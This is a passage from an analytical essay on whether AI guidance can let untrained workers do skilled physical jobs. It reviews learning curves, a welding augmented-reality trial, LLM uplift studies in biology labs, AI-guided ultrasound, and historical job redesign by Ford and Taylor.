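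The law owes much of its fame to a 1959 article by the British psychologist Ted Crossman, which textbooks usually cite for its data on cigar making. Some retellings have distorted the study, and Wikipedia once attributed the data to a single cigar roller in Cuba. Rosenbaum and Janczyk went back to Crossman's article and thesis and found that the data came from ten women with differing amounts of experience, who operated special-purpose cigar-making machines in the same workshop. Women who had made more cigars took less time over each one, and the times were still falling slightly beyond ten million cigars. Even at one cigar every five seconds, it takes about seven working years to make that many.

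Crossman apparently compared workers at different stages and did not follow each of them for years. That weakens the evidence, because slow workers may leave the job, which would make the most experienced women faster than average even if nobody improved. Such departures are unlikely to explain the whole curve, since Crossman found the same pattern in card sorting, adding digits and operating a lathe.

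Crossman thought the law holds because people vary their method by chance and keep whatever is faster. Improvements become rarer because a good method is hard to beat at random. An AI that had watched ten thousand cigar makers could tell a new one the best method on her first morning. This might save her years of searching, but only for things she can do on request, such as picking up the leaf with her left hand. She would still have to find the small adjustments of timing and pressure herself.

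The power law also fits groups better than it fits people. As Rosenbaum and Janczyk report, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort showed in 2000 that an exponential curve describes individual learners more accurately:

T(n) = c + a × e^(−kn)

On this curve, a learner approaches a final time c and then effectively stops improving, whereas the power law above has no such limit. Averaging across people can create this difference by itself. If some people finish improving within a day and others take a month, the group's average keeps falling slowly for a month, although nobody in the group learned that way. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) found that a delayed exponential, in which learning starts slowly before it speeds up, fitted the data best in a clear majority of the tasks examined.

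A firm that hires a thousand directed workers could use the average curve to plan its output, but much less reliably to predict how any one of them will do. A worker who has hardly improved by lunchtime on her first day may be about to, and another may already be close to her limit, which could be well short of what the job needs. All these curves also measure how long the work takes. As Rosenbaum and Janczyk observe, a violinist who practises a slow movement for years is not trying to finish it sooner, and making a weld quickly does not make it stronger.

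### Instructions that get in the way

An AI coach could also give too much instruction. Stanley and Krakauer cite work by Sian Beilock and colleagues, who found that experts perform worse when they monitor their movements step by step. Toner lists the psychologists Rich Masters and Jon Maxwell among those who believe that implicit knowledge guides skilled action, which therefore needs no conscious monitoring. A skilled welder might well weld worse with a running commentary on her wrist, but a novice might not, since she has no smooth routine to disrupt and may not know which part of the movement to attend to.

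People's movements sometimes adjust regardless of what they intend. In an experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer, which Stanley and Krakauer mention, healthy people adapted to a visual distortion even though doing so went against their intentions. The study's title describes this as an implicit plan overriding an explicit strategy. A worker may therefore understand an AI's instruction and try to follow it, yet her hand may gradually do something else.

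Help during practice can also make people look more skilled than they are. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* compared people who traced a curve while a device reduced their errors, enlarged them or left them unchanged. During practice, the group with reduced errors was the fastest, and the group with enlarged errors was the least accurate. Yet the study concluded that practising with enlarged errors helped people learn the task.

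This is a serious warning for an instructor, whose pupils will one day work alone. A directed worker, however, can keep her headset on. If an arrow in her display keeps her accurate, it hardly matters whether she would be accurate without it, provided the display works wherever she does. She has to learn only what the guidance can't give her quickly enough, and in welding that may include much of what her hand does.

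### Twenty-four novices in a welding booth

The closest experiment to the woman at the bench took place at Carnegie Mellon University. Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026), in *WeldAR*, built a Meta Quest 3 headset into a welding helmet and attached a motion tracker to the torch. The headset showed the wearer her surroundings through its cameras and drew guidance over them while she welded with a live arc. The system measured four things 90 times a second and showed her whether each was within its target range:

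- the distance from the torch's contact tip to the plate, which should be 6 to 15 mm
- the work angle, the torch's tilt across the line of the weld, with a target of 75 to 90 degrees from the plate
- the travel angle, its tilt along the line, which should be within 10 degrees of upright
- the travel speed, which should be 15 to 25 inches a minute, or roughly 6 to 11 mm a second

A value within range appeared in green. Otherwise the display turned red and indicated the problem, for example with an arrow or the words "Too fast". Because the system compared each measurement with fixed limits, it didn't need AI to interpret the scene, and it avoided the delay of spoken advice.

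The researchers analysed data from 24 adults with no welding training. Twelve began with the headset's guidance and twelve with instructional videos, which they watched before practising without feedback. Each person welded 16 lines while learning the four measures one at a time, then 12 lines that combined them, and then 6 test lines with no guidance. The session took about 25 minutes. After a ten-minute break, everyone repeated it with the other method. They wore the helmet throughout, so its weight and poor visibility affected both groups.

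In the first unassisted test, people trained with live guidance stayed closer to the target ranges than those trained with videos (p = 0.032). They did better on work angle (p = 0.007) and travel speed (p = 0.031). The groups did not detectably differ in distance from the plate, and differed at most weakly in travel angle. Because Xu and colleagues made several such comparisons, they set a stricter threshold of 0.0083, so the overall result is significant only if 0.032 already includes that correction. Other values in the paper suggest that it does, but with twelve people in each group, the test would be worth repeating.

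The second session is harder to interpret. People who moved from the guidance to the videos did about as well in their second test as in their first, while those who moved from the videos to the guidance did much better. This second group took the video test first, so its performance improved when it gained the headset's support, rather than dropping markedly when it lost that support, as Xu and colleagues describe. By the second test, its members had also welded twice as many lines. Extra practice probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the other group had just as much and did not improve, though it had less room to.

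The equipment may be why distance showed no benefit. Sixteen people had trouble seeing the plate or aiming at it through the helmet, and the headset gave them a poor sense of depth. The tracker's distance error averaged about 2.6 mm, more than a quarter of the 9 mm target range, but it measured angles to within about a degree.

In interviews, 20 of the 24 participants mentioned the sound of the weld as a cue, and nine mentioned vibration or stability in the torch, although nobody had told them to rely on either. Six said the display became distracting once they began to notice such things. Nine said the red signals made them anxious, and one of them described stopping in a panic whenever something turned red. Another participant said the headset showed her that her angle was wrong but not how to correct it, and that watching an expert's hands in the video had helped with that. A system that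 faded out its signals as a worker improved might keep the benefit and avoid some of the distraction, but Xu and colleagues have not yet tested one.

This is good evidence that live feedback can shorten early practice. Less than half an hour of it gave novices better control of two difficult movements, and they kept the improvement after the guidance was removed. But the comparison group was fairly easy to outperform, because the people who watched videos had nobody to tell them what they were doing wrong. An apprentice has an instructor, although the instructor often sees the weld only after it has cooled.

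The experiment gives little evidence about professional standards. A novice can be much closer to the target range than another novice and still be far from good enough for a shipyard to employ. The tests came immediately after training, so they don't show what the novices would have retained a week later. The scores measured how the novices moved the torch, not whether the metal had fused properly or how much load it would bear. The novices also worked on small flat plates about 3 mm thick, which is easier than joining two plates at a right angle, let alone welding overhead.

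### Jobs that can absorb slowness and scrap

Employers do not always need an expert's hand. If a worker spoils a fraction s of the parts she makes, the cost of each good part is

(m + wt) / (1 − s)

where m is the cost of materials, w the hourly wage and t the hours spent on each part. Suppose a skilled worker earns $40 an hour, takes three minutes over a part with $2 of material in it, and spoils 2%. A good part costs $4.08. A directed worker on $15 an hour who takes twice as long and spoils 15% makes one for $4.12, almost the same. If the material costs $200, however, the figures are about $206 and $237, and the cheaper wage no longer comes close to paying for the scrap. Slowness is also expensive when the worker occupies a costly machine. If the machine costs $100 an hour, three extra minutes add $5 to every part, before any scrap.

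A lack of manual skill is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle in jobs where workers can go at their own pace and mistakes are easy to undo. Bolting parts together, plugging in cables, changing filters and loading machines are mostly of this kind. In the bicycle repairs, a student's mechanical skill made much less difference than having a remote expert to ask. A worker directed by an AI could start such jobs on her first day and get faster with practice.

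Sewing a straight seam or soldering a connector takes more control, but the worker repeats the movement hundreds of times a shift and each failure wastes little. A few days of practice on scrap material might be enough, especially with live feedback, although the WeldAR experiment covers only the first half-hour of such practice.

AI direction is least able to make up for a worker's lack of practice when a precise movement has to continue at a set speed and the workpiece is too valuable to spoil. Examples include welding a pressure vessel and repairing by hand a large casting that took weeks to make. Tools that hold the work or guide the torch can make some of these jobs easier. For the rest, the worker has to practise on cheaper metal first, and the AI helps by shortening that practice.

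The need for practice is harder to judge in rare repairs. A technician who replaces a particular pump seal twice a year never gets much practice at it, but if the plant can leave the pump off, she can take a minute over a movement that an expert would make in five seconds. She is more likely to fail because she lacks information or cannot reach the bolt than because her hands are unsteady.

The cost formula also assumes that somebody finds every spoiled part before it leaves the factory. A crooked seam is easy to spot, but a weld can look sound and still contain a gap where the metal never fused. Finding that gap may take an X-ray or an ultrasonic test. A shop that checks a few of a trusted welder's joints might have to check all of a novice's, and somebody has to know how to test them.

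## Trials in which AI guided novices

Several research teams have given untrained people a physical job and an AI to help with it, then counted how many succeeded. In some trials the AI answered typed questions, while in others it directed the work by presenting each step without being asked. The largest trial tested advice on request, but directed labour depends on continuous direction.

### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

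*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that recruited 153 people in the Boston area and tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. A co-author explained the timing in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that ability at the bench.

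Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The virus they used was harmless.

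Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate someone working without a teacher, so they gave participants an objective for each task but no procedure. Participants had to work out the method, learn the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. An employer would instead lay out the right parts and provide a list of steps.

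The models received only what participants typed or photographed. Participants with access to them sent about 23 prompts a day, roughly one every ten minutes, and 40% never uploaded an image. A model therefore could not detect a mistake at the bench unless the person making it thought to ask.

| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (micropipetting) | 82% | 78% |
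| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (molecular cloning) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues give the rates for cell culture and the core sequence, and the other rates can be calculated from the differences and ratios they report. They had chosen the core sequence in advance as the main outcome. Four people with models completed it, and five without. That shows no sign of a benefit, but nine successes among 153 people leave a wide range of effects possible. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished,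 the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to LLMs multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. The group with LLMs was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These leads are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a lead at one step tends to carry over to the next.

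The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing without contaminating them. The P value was 0.059 in a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from the models. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 62% without (P = 0.025), although Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. People with models typically succeeded after three attempts rather than four, and on average about six days sooner.

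The internet-only result for cell culture may matter more for the proposal to replace skilled workers. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be difficult because laboratory staff traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the people who had only websites and videos succeeded. Some of what mentors teach was apparently relational tacit knowledge that somebody had already put online, and people may have learned the rest through eight weeks of trial and error.

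Micropipetting was the trial's closest test of manual skill. Participants had to dispense very small volumes with an error of no more than 5%, and about four in five people in each group learned to do it without a teacher. Typed advice from the models may have shortened the practice a little. The median number of attempts before success was five with models and eight without, and the median time was about two days with models and three without. However, one statistical test found a difference in speed (P = 0.016) and another did not (P = 0.36).

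In cloning, participants needed to know which DNA fragments and materials to use, and the models often gave them wrong answers. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Because the core sequence includes cloning, these wrong answers probably lowered the main result too. They aren't evidence against the ability of an AI with full informational knowledge to guide novices.

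Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as sterile technique better from a demonstration than from text. Between weeks two and eight, people who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Using the models more did not detectably improve a participant's chances of success in cell culture. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. Each additional standard deviation in reasoning ability multiplied the odds of success by about 1.9, while access to the models multiplied them by about 1.8. The participants who took the test averaged about 115, where 100 is typical, so a factory hiring from the general population might see worse results.

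### Smaller laboratory studies

Models seem to help novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with another study in which all the tasks were on a computer and novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. The studies set different tasks, which limits what can be concluded from the contrast between that figure and the trial's 1.4. Hong and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that biology benchmarks use questions phrased in an expert's terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer.

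*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the others. Even if the model made no difference, its users would lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. An expert helped when a participant was stuck, so the study doesn't show what the novices could have done with the model alone.

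Romero-Severson and colleagues had first tried something more like directed labour, in which volunteers could speak to a version of ChatGPT and show it video. The volunteers found it distracting and fell back on written instructions. The model also kept telling people to press a red button on a machine that had none, and a novice who has never seen the machine may spend time looking for it. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the error, although its answers were often long enough to slow people down as they read.

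According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, internal studies at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. The novices' success does not show that the model was responsible, since more than half of Hong and colleagues' internet-only group succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues list AISI's report among earlier hands-on studies that had ten or fewer participants, covered a short period, or both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and still considers tacit knowledge and experimental skill significant barriers for non-experts.

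### Direction through a headset

Bellos and colleagues' headset assistant directed people throughout each task, though the tasks were much easier. Twelve university students made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. Each student did every task three times, once with the headset, once with detailed paper instructions, and once with only the task's name and a short description of the goal. The order varied between students. Sessions averaged a little under five minutes.

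On first attempts, 70% of the students with the headset succeeded, compared with 29% of those with paper instructions and 20% of those without help. The headset made them slower, at 187 seconds on average compared with 144 on paper and 106 unaided. But if each failure means starting again with the same chance of success, the average time per success is

t / p

where t is the time for one attempt and p the chance that it succeeds. This comes to about 4.4 minutes with the headset, 8.4 with paper and 8.9 unaided. In practice, people improve when they try again, so the real gap would be smaller.

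Bellos and colleagues don't report how many attempts each percentage is based on, or any significance tests. The groups could have been very small, since seven successes in ten make 70% and two in seven make 29%. The annotators also checked the order of the unaided students' steps against a set recipe that these students had never seen, which may be why people who have presumably made tea before did so badly.

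The comparison with paper is more useful because those students had the steps. They made errors on 18% of steps, hardly more than the 16% with the headset, yet they failed the whole task far more often. If errors were independent and any error ruined the task, about 30% of students with paper and 34% with the headset would complete a six-step task. Direction may therefore have helped mainly by letting people recover from errors before they ruined the task. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which checking each step helped more than making every instruction slightly more reliable. There were so few attempts that the pattern could also be due to chance.

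The headset's advantage did not come from a highly capable model, since part of the system ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models in the laboratory trial. The software that recognised the steps most accurately needed training on each task and worked in a familiar room. The laptop and headset cost about $9,000, and the language model added a fifth of a cent per session. Unlike the laboratory trial, this small study tests the proposal under something like full informational knowledge, because the assistant already had the right procedure.

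After one run guided by the headset, 67% of the students' unaided attempts succeeded. Of the students who had instead followed the paper instructions once, 50% then succeeded unaided. This is a fairer comparison than with the 20% who succeeded unaided at first, because the second attempt benefited from repetition as well as from the headset. No student did a task unaided twice, so the study didn't measure how much students learn from repetition alone.

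*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends that training studies separately measure whether trainees can finish the task at hand, remember it later, apply it to a new example, and work without the glasses.

*Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guidance works better when it shows the worker's own surroundings. The researchers built a headset system that generates a picture of how each finished step should look in those surroundings, along with a short video of how to do it. The 24 participants arranged flowers, set a table, made a matcha latte and shaped mochi. They had generated guidance for half of the tasks and guidance the researchers had prepared in advance for the other half. They worked at their own pace and told the system when they had finished each step.

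With generated guidance, people met 92.8% of the quality criteria, compared with 86.6% with the prepared version. They took about the same time overall but decided more quickly that a step was finished (in 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5), and some said they had compared their work with the picture. Table setting seemed to go worse with generated guidance (84% compared with 91%), perhaps because convention determines where a dessert spoon goes and the pictures sometimes put it elsewhere, but a difference on one task could easily be chance.

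The pictures and videos were often wrong. In a preliminary test of Google's 2026 models, 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos had at least one fault. During the trial, participants noticed guidance that seemed incorrect, impossible, outdated or mismatched in 26 of 48 tasks, compared with 21 of 48 with the prepared version. Obvious errors, such as a cup with two handles, did no harm. Plausible errors were harder to deal with, because people could not tell whether the picture or their own work was at fault. One participant didn't know what to do when the matcha would not go through the sieve as smoothly as it did in the video.

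Wu and colleagues avoided much of the delay by generating guidance for later steps in advance. About 94% of the images and 72% of the videos were ready when their step began, counting only those that arrived before the step ended. The video usually wasn't ready in time for quick steps such as adding flowers to a bouquet. Preparing guidance in advance works when the AI can predict the next state of the work, which is easier when someone is following a recipe than when they are repairing something.

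### Scanning hearts and lungs

An ultrasound operator slides, tilts and turns a probe on the patient's skin until the organ appears from the right angle, and a small slip can lose the picture. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Caption Guidance, the first software it had approved to guide people while they take medical images. The software gives the operator directions for moving the probe, displays an image-quality meter, and automatically saves a clip when the image is good enough.

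Narang and colleagues published the main study of the software in 2021. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that eight nurses who had never used ultrasound took a short course and then used the software to scan the hearts of 240 patients at two American hospitals. A panel of experts who did not know who had taken the images found 98.8% of the scans good enough to judge the size and function of the left ventricle and to look for fluid around the heart, and 92.5% good enough to judge the size of the right ventricle. The panel assessed whether the images could answer a limited set of questions, not whether patients got the right diagnosis. The rates also don't show how many usable scans the nurses would have produced with the course alone.

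The success is a little surprising given the findings on continuous movements in the previous sections, but the software has two advantages over an AI watching a welder through a head-mounted camera. It gets the ultrasound picture directly, so the operator's hand can't block the view, and its quality meter responds faster than a spoken sentence. The operator can move slightly, watch the meter, and move back if the reading falls.

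The task is also much more forgiving than it looks. To record a view, the operator needs to hold the probe correctly only once. If each try has a chance q of working and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A weld has to be good along its whole length, so if each of its n sections is good with chance q, the chance that all of them are is

qⁿ

AI direction can work well for a delicate movement if the worker can keep trying without penalty and a sensor can detect success. A novice who positions the probe correctly only one time in five has about a 96% chance of recording the view within 15 tries. In welding, one bad section spoils the whole weld, so a novice who gets each section right 95% of the time still spoils more than half of her 15-section welds.

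AI-guided scanning has gone less smoothly in rural and remote communities. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* reports on 181 patients scanned by nurses, health workers and general physicians who had studied online, spent one day in a laboratory and received online mentoring. The operators obtained diagnostic images in 72% of views taken from beside the breastbone and 55% of those taken from near the tip of the heart. They weren't necessarily worse than the operators in the American hospitals, because the study may have used a stricter standard.

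Practice still made a difference with the AI's help. From an operator's eleventh scan onwards, the odds of a diagnostic scan were about 2.9 times as high as in their first ten, enough to raise a 50% chance to 74%. Some of this increase could be because better operators did more scans. Physicians also had almost four times the odds of other staff, which suggests that the software did not fully replace their knowledge of the body.

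In a 2025 study by Baloescu and colleagues, AI directed health professionals with little experience of lung scanning. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* explains that the software guided them through eight zones of the chest and captured the images automatically. *Advances in bedside imaging* reports no significant difference in diagnostic quality between their scans and those of experts. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, but it agrees with the result of the heart study. The standard sequence of zones makes lung scanning easier to direct, because the next instruction doesn't depend much on what the operator finds.

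*Advances in bedside imaging* describes another study, mainly of patients with severe dengue or sepsis, in which AI raised non-experts' accuracy in interpreting lung scans from 68% to 93%. Interpreting scans needs no manual skill, so in principle an AI could do all of it. A nurse with such software would hold the probe while the AI interpreted the images and made the decisions, as the proposal describes.

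### What could explain the different results

The table compares the trials on the features most likely to matter. The entries for tolerance and manual demand are rough judgements.

| Trial | Length of task | Feedback from the AI | Tolerance for error | Demand on the hands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Weeks | Answers on request, some of them wrong | Low within an attempt, but unlimited attempts | Moderate | 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% with internet only |
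| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Three days | Answers on request, with human help when stuck | Low within an attempt, with two attempts | Moderate | 3 of 5 succeeded first time, compared with 1 of 5 with internet only |
| Bellos and colleagues | Minutes | Direction throughout, from a correct list of steps | High for food, lower for the tourniquet | Low | 70% succeeded first time, compared with 29% on paper and 20% unaided |
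| Wu and colleagues | Minutes | Pictures and videos for each step, sometimes faulty | High | Low to moderate | 92.8% of quality criteria met, compared with 86.6% with prepared guidance |
| Heart scans by nurses | One scan | Direction throughout, with a quality meter | High, since the operator can try again | High | 98.8% adequate for the main questions |
| Heart scans in remote communities | One scan | Direction throughout | High | High | 72% and 55% of images diagnostic, depending on the view |
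| Lung scans | One scan of eight zones | Direction throughout, with automatic capture | High | Moderate to high | No significant difference from experts |

The most encouraging results come from trials in which the AI directed people throughout. But those trials also had short tasks, a known procedure and plenty of tolerance for error, while the large laboratory trial had none of these advantages, except that participants could make repeated attempts. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to direction. The bicycle repairs are better evidence that live help itself matters, because a remote human expert roughly halved the time taken by people who already had a manual.

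The length of the laboratory task explains the low success rates better than it explains the small gap between the groups. Suppose an AI raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 95%. Over five steps, the chance of completing the job rises from 59% to 77%. Over 30 steps, it rises from 4% to 21%, five times as high. If help improved every step equally, a long task should show a larger relative benefit than a short one. The gap in the laboratory may have been small because the models gave poor answers about cloning, and help with the other steps is of little use to somebody who can't get past that one.

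The comparison groups also differed, since Hong and colleagues' internet-only group had YouTube, while Bellos and colleagues' unaided students had a task name and a sentence or two. The timing of the tests favoured the headset too, because Bellos and colleagues counted first attempts, while Hong and colleagues gave people eight weeks to catch up. If an AI mainly speeds up the start of learning, its benefit would look large on a first attempt and small at the end of a summer. Participants with models saved six days in cell culture, which fits this explanation. A faster start could be worth a good deal to an employer with high staff turnover, even if everybody eventually reaches the same level.

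The manual difficulty of a task does not predict the results well. Ultrasound needs finer control than making a quesadilla, yet the nurses did very well. This suggests that the consequences of a failed movement matter more than its difficulty. However, the ultrasound operators were health professionals with some training who were used to handling patients, while most of the other participants were students or office staff. WeldAR is the only trial so far that combines high manual demand with a process that can't be paused.

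Stronger models would probably improve some of these results more than others. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold for later systems, and GPT-5 became available to their participants only about two weeks before the study ended. Better models should give fewer wrong answers about cloning and refer less often to red buttons that do not exist. But a better model would not by itself let the AI see the bench, and Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality might suit novices better than typed conversation.

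A trial with an industrial job could separate the effect of direction from that of information. Researchers might ask novices to rebuild a pump, giving half of them an AI with a verified procedure and the other half an AI that has to work one out. Within each half, the AI would direct some people throughout and answer questions from the rest. Each comparison needs about 90 people on either side to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70%. Every participant counts towards both comparisons, so 180 people would be enough, 27 more than Hong and colleagues recruited.

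## Redesigning jobs so that untrained people can do them

An employer who can't find a welder can give a novice part of the welder's job. Most skilled jobs mix a few operations that need a trained eye or hand with a lot of fetching, clamping and fastening that almost anybody could do. Whoever directs the work can separate the two, build the precision into tools, and leave loading, fastening and simple checks to untrained people. The remainder premise depends on how far this can go. It has a longer industrial record than the other premises, because factories were redesigning jobs for unskilled workers more than a century ago.

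### Dividing the work

The simplest method is to split a job into short tasks and give each one to a different person. Henry Ford's *My Life and Work* (1922) describes how his company did this in 1913 with the flywheel magneto, which supplied the current for the engine's ignition. Until then, one man had assembled each magneto in about 20 minutes. The company divided the work into 29 operations along a moving line, and the labour time per magneto fell to 13 minutes 10 seconds. Raising the line by eight inches cut it to seven minutes, and adjusting the line's speed cut it to five.

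Ford's starting figure looks too high, because he also writes that a man working alone finished 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day, or one every 14 or 15 minutes or so. If that is right, dividing the work saved little time at first, and most of the gain came from adjusting the line's height and speed.

Dividing the work also gives novices more practice. If one person did each of the 29 operations, each had about ten seconds of work per magneto and repeated it nearly 2,800 times in an eight-hour day. By lunchtime, a newcomer had practised the operation more often than a man building whole magnetos would in a month. Dividing the work this way only makes sense for a factory that needs thousands of identical magnetos and can keep 29 people supplied at the same pace.

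### Building precision into tools

A fixture holds a workpiece in the right position, and a jig also guides the tool. To drill four holes in a plate without a jig, a worker has to measure and mark their positions, then keep the drill upright as it starts to cut. With a jig, she drops the plate into a frame, closes a clamp and pushes the drill through each of four hardened steel sleeves. The jig removes nearly all of the scatter that spoken corrections can't reduce. But if the toolmaker set one sleeve half a millimetre out, every plate will have the same error in that hole.

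Tools can also simplify measurement. If a hole has to be between 10.00 and 10.02 mm wide, measuring it directly takes a delicate instrument and some practice. A go/no-go gauge is a steel plug with one end 10.00 mm across, which should slide in, and another 10.02 mm across, which should not. Almost anybody can use it after a few minutes. However, it doesn't show that the holes are slowly getting wider, so a worker may not discover that a drill is worn until the parts start to fail.

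Ford's company went further with the hardening of steel tools. Traditionally, an expert had judged the heat of the furnace. The company installed a pyrometer, an instrument for measuring high temperatures, where the operator couldn't see it, and he followed coloured electric lights instead. He was in effect a directed worker, and the lights were much easier to follow than an instruction such as "a little hotter". Somebody else still had to know the right temperature for each steel. If the pyrometer went wrong, an operator who had never learned to judge hot metal might spoil a whole batch without noticing.

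### Moving the work somewhere easier

Prefabrication means building large pieces in a workshop and joining them on site. Workers can turn over a ship section built on land, so that a weld that would have been overhead inside the hull is on a flat surface at waist height. The woman at the welding bench would then work in conditions close to those of her first lesson. But the workshop has to measure more accurately, because the sections must fit when they arrive, and the yard needs a crane that can lift them.

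Replacing whole modules does something similar for repairs. A directed worker unbolts the pump, bolts in a spare and sends the old one to a workshop, where a skilled mechanic finds and replaces the worn seal. Suppose a site has 200 identical pumps, each of which fails about once every four years, and the workshop takes two weeks to return one. On average, about two pumps are away at any time. If failures are independent, five spares are enough about 99% of the time. One mechanic can handle the repairs for all 200 pumps, which come to about 50 a year. If the pumps were all different, the site would need a spare for each one.

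The spare also has to be easy to connect. Engineers can use plugs that fit only one way round, pins that line up the unit before anyone tightens a bolt, and funnel-shaped sockets. Suppose a worker reaches behind a panel to insert a plug she cannot see, and her side-to-side aim varies with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the socket allows only 0.1 mm of play, about 2% of attempts succeed. With a funnel 5 mm wide at the mouth, the plug lands inside on about 79% of attempts, and the funnel guides it the rest of the way.

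### Fifty steps in sequence

Errors build up over a long production sequence just as they do over a chain of instructions. If a product needs 50 steps, and workers do each one correctly 99% of the time, the share of units that come out right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

At 99.9% per step it is about 0.95. A factory can also get from 61% to 95% without more reliable workers, by checking each step. If a worker makes an error with probability e, a check catches a fraction c of the errors, and rework repairs everything the check catches, the share of good units is

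[1 − e(1 − c)]⁵⁰

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is again about 95%, so a gauge that catches nine errors out of ten has the same effect as cutting the worker's error rate tenfold. If a tired inspector catches only seven out of ten, the share falls to 86%.

Rework can't fix every fault. A worker can tighten a loose bolt, but a hole that is too wide usually means scrap. Suppose rework saves half of the units that fail a check, and the factory scraps the rest immediately. Of every 100 units started, about 76 come out right, 20 become scrap along the way and 4 leave with a hidden fault. If the factory instead replaced the checks and rework with a single final test that catches nine out of ten faulty units, about four bad units would still get through, but only 61 would be good, and the factory would have completed all 50 steps on every unit it threw away.

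Checks can also reject good work. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of correctly done steps, more than half of the rejected pieces will be good. These calculations assume that errors are independent, but in a factory they often aren't. A badly set machine spoils every part until somebody notices, so frequent checks reduce the number of spoiled parts.

### How long Ford's jobs took to learn

Ford gives the time that people needed to become proficient in the jobs at his plant.

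| Training time | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 43% |
| One day to one week | 36% |
| One to two weeks | 6% |
| One month to one year | 14% |
| One to six years | 1% |

85% of the jobs took no more than two weeks to learn. Trades such as toolmaking and die sinking (cutting the steel forms that shape other parts) took the longest.

These are shares of jobs, and the shares of workers may have been different. In a survey of physical demands, the company counted 7,882 different jobs, some of which must have employed far more people than others. Ford was also describing people who stayed. He writes that anyone who had not learned a job within a few hours or days would never be of any use to the company. Many others chose to leave. In 1919, the company dropped 10,334 people who had been absent for more than ten days without notice. It could withstand such losses partly because replacements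 learned quickly.

If most jobs in a well-designed factory can be learned in less than a week without AI, as they could at Ford, AI direction can save only a few days on each. It could save much more on the 14% of Ford's jobs that took between a month and a year to learn. That depends on whether they took so long because they required knowledge rather than manual skill, and Ford doesn't distinguish between the two.

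### Taylor and Braverman

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor had already set out a general theory of this kind of redesign in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). He argued that managers should collect the knowledge that workers carried in their heads, turn it into rules and give it back to them as instructions. In his best-known example, a labourer at Bethlehem Steel loaded 47.5 tons of iron a day instead of 12.5 because a supervisor told him when to lift, walk and rest. Historians have since doubted much of this story.

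Machinists used to choose the speed and depth of a cut in metal from experience. Taylor and his colleagues spent about 26 years measuring how twelve variables affected the best speed, then put the results on a slide rule that gave an answer in under a minute. By Taylor's account, even experienced machinists had been running their machines far too slowly. If so, some of what looked like tacit knowledge was a rough guess at a measurable quantity. The slide rule did not replace the machinist's manual skill, however.

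Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who had trained as a coppersmith, made the classic criticism of this kind of job redesign in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that scientific management took knowledge away from workers and gave it to managers, and so separated the planning of work from the doing of it. A worker who knows only a fragment of a trade is cheap to replace and has little bargaining power. Critics reply that Braverman underestimated how much workers resisted and how many new skills the new machines required.

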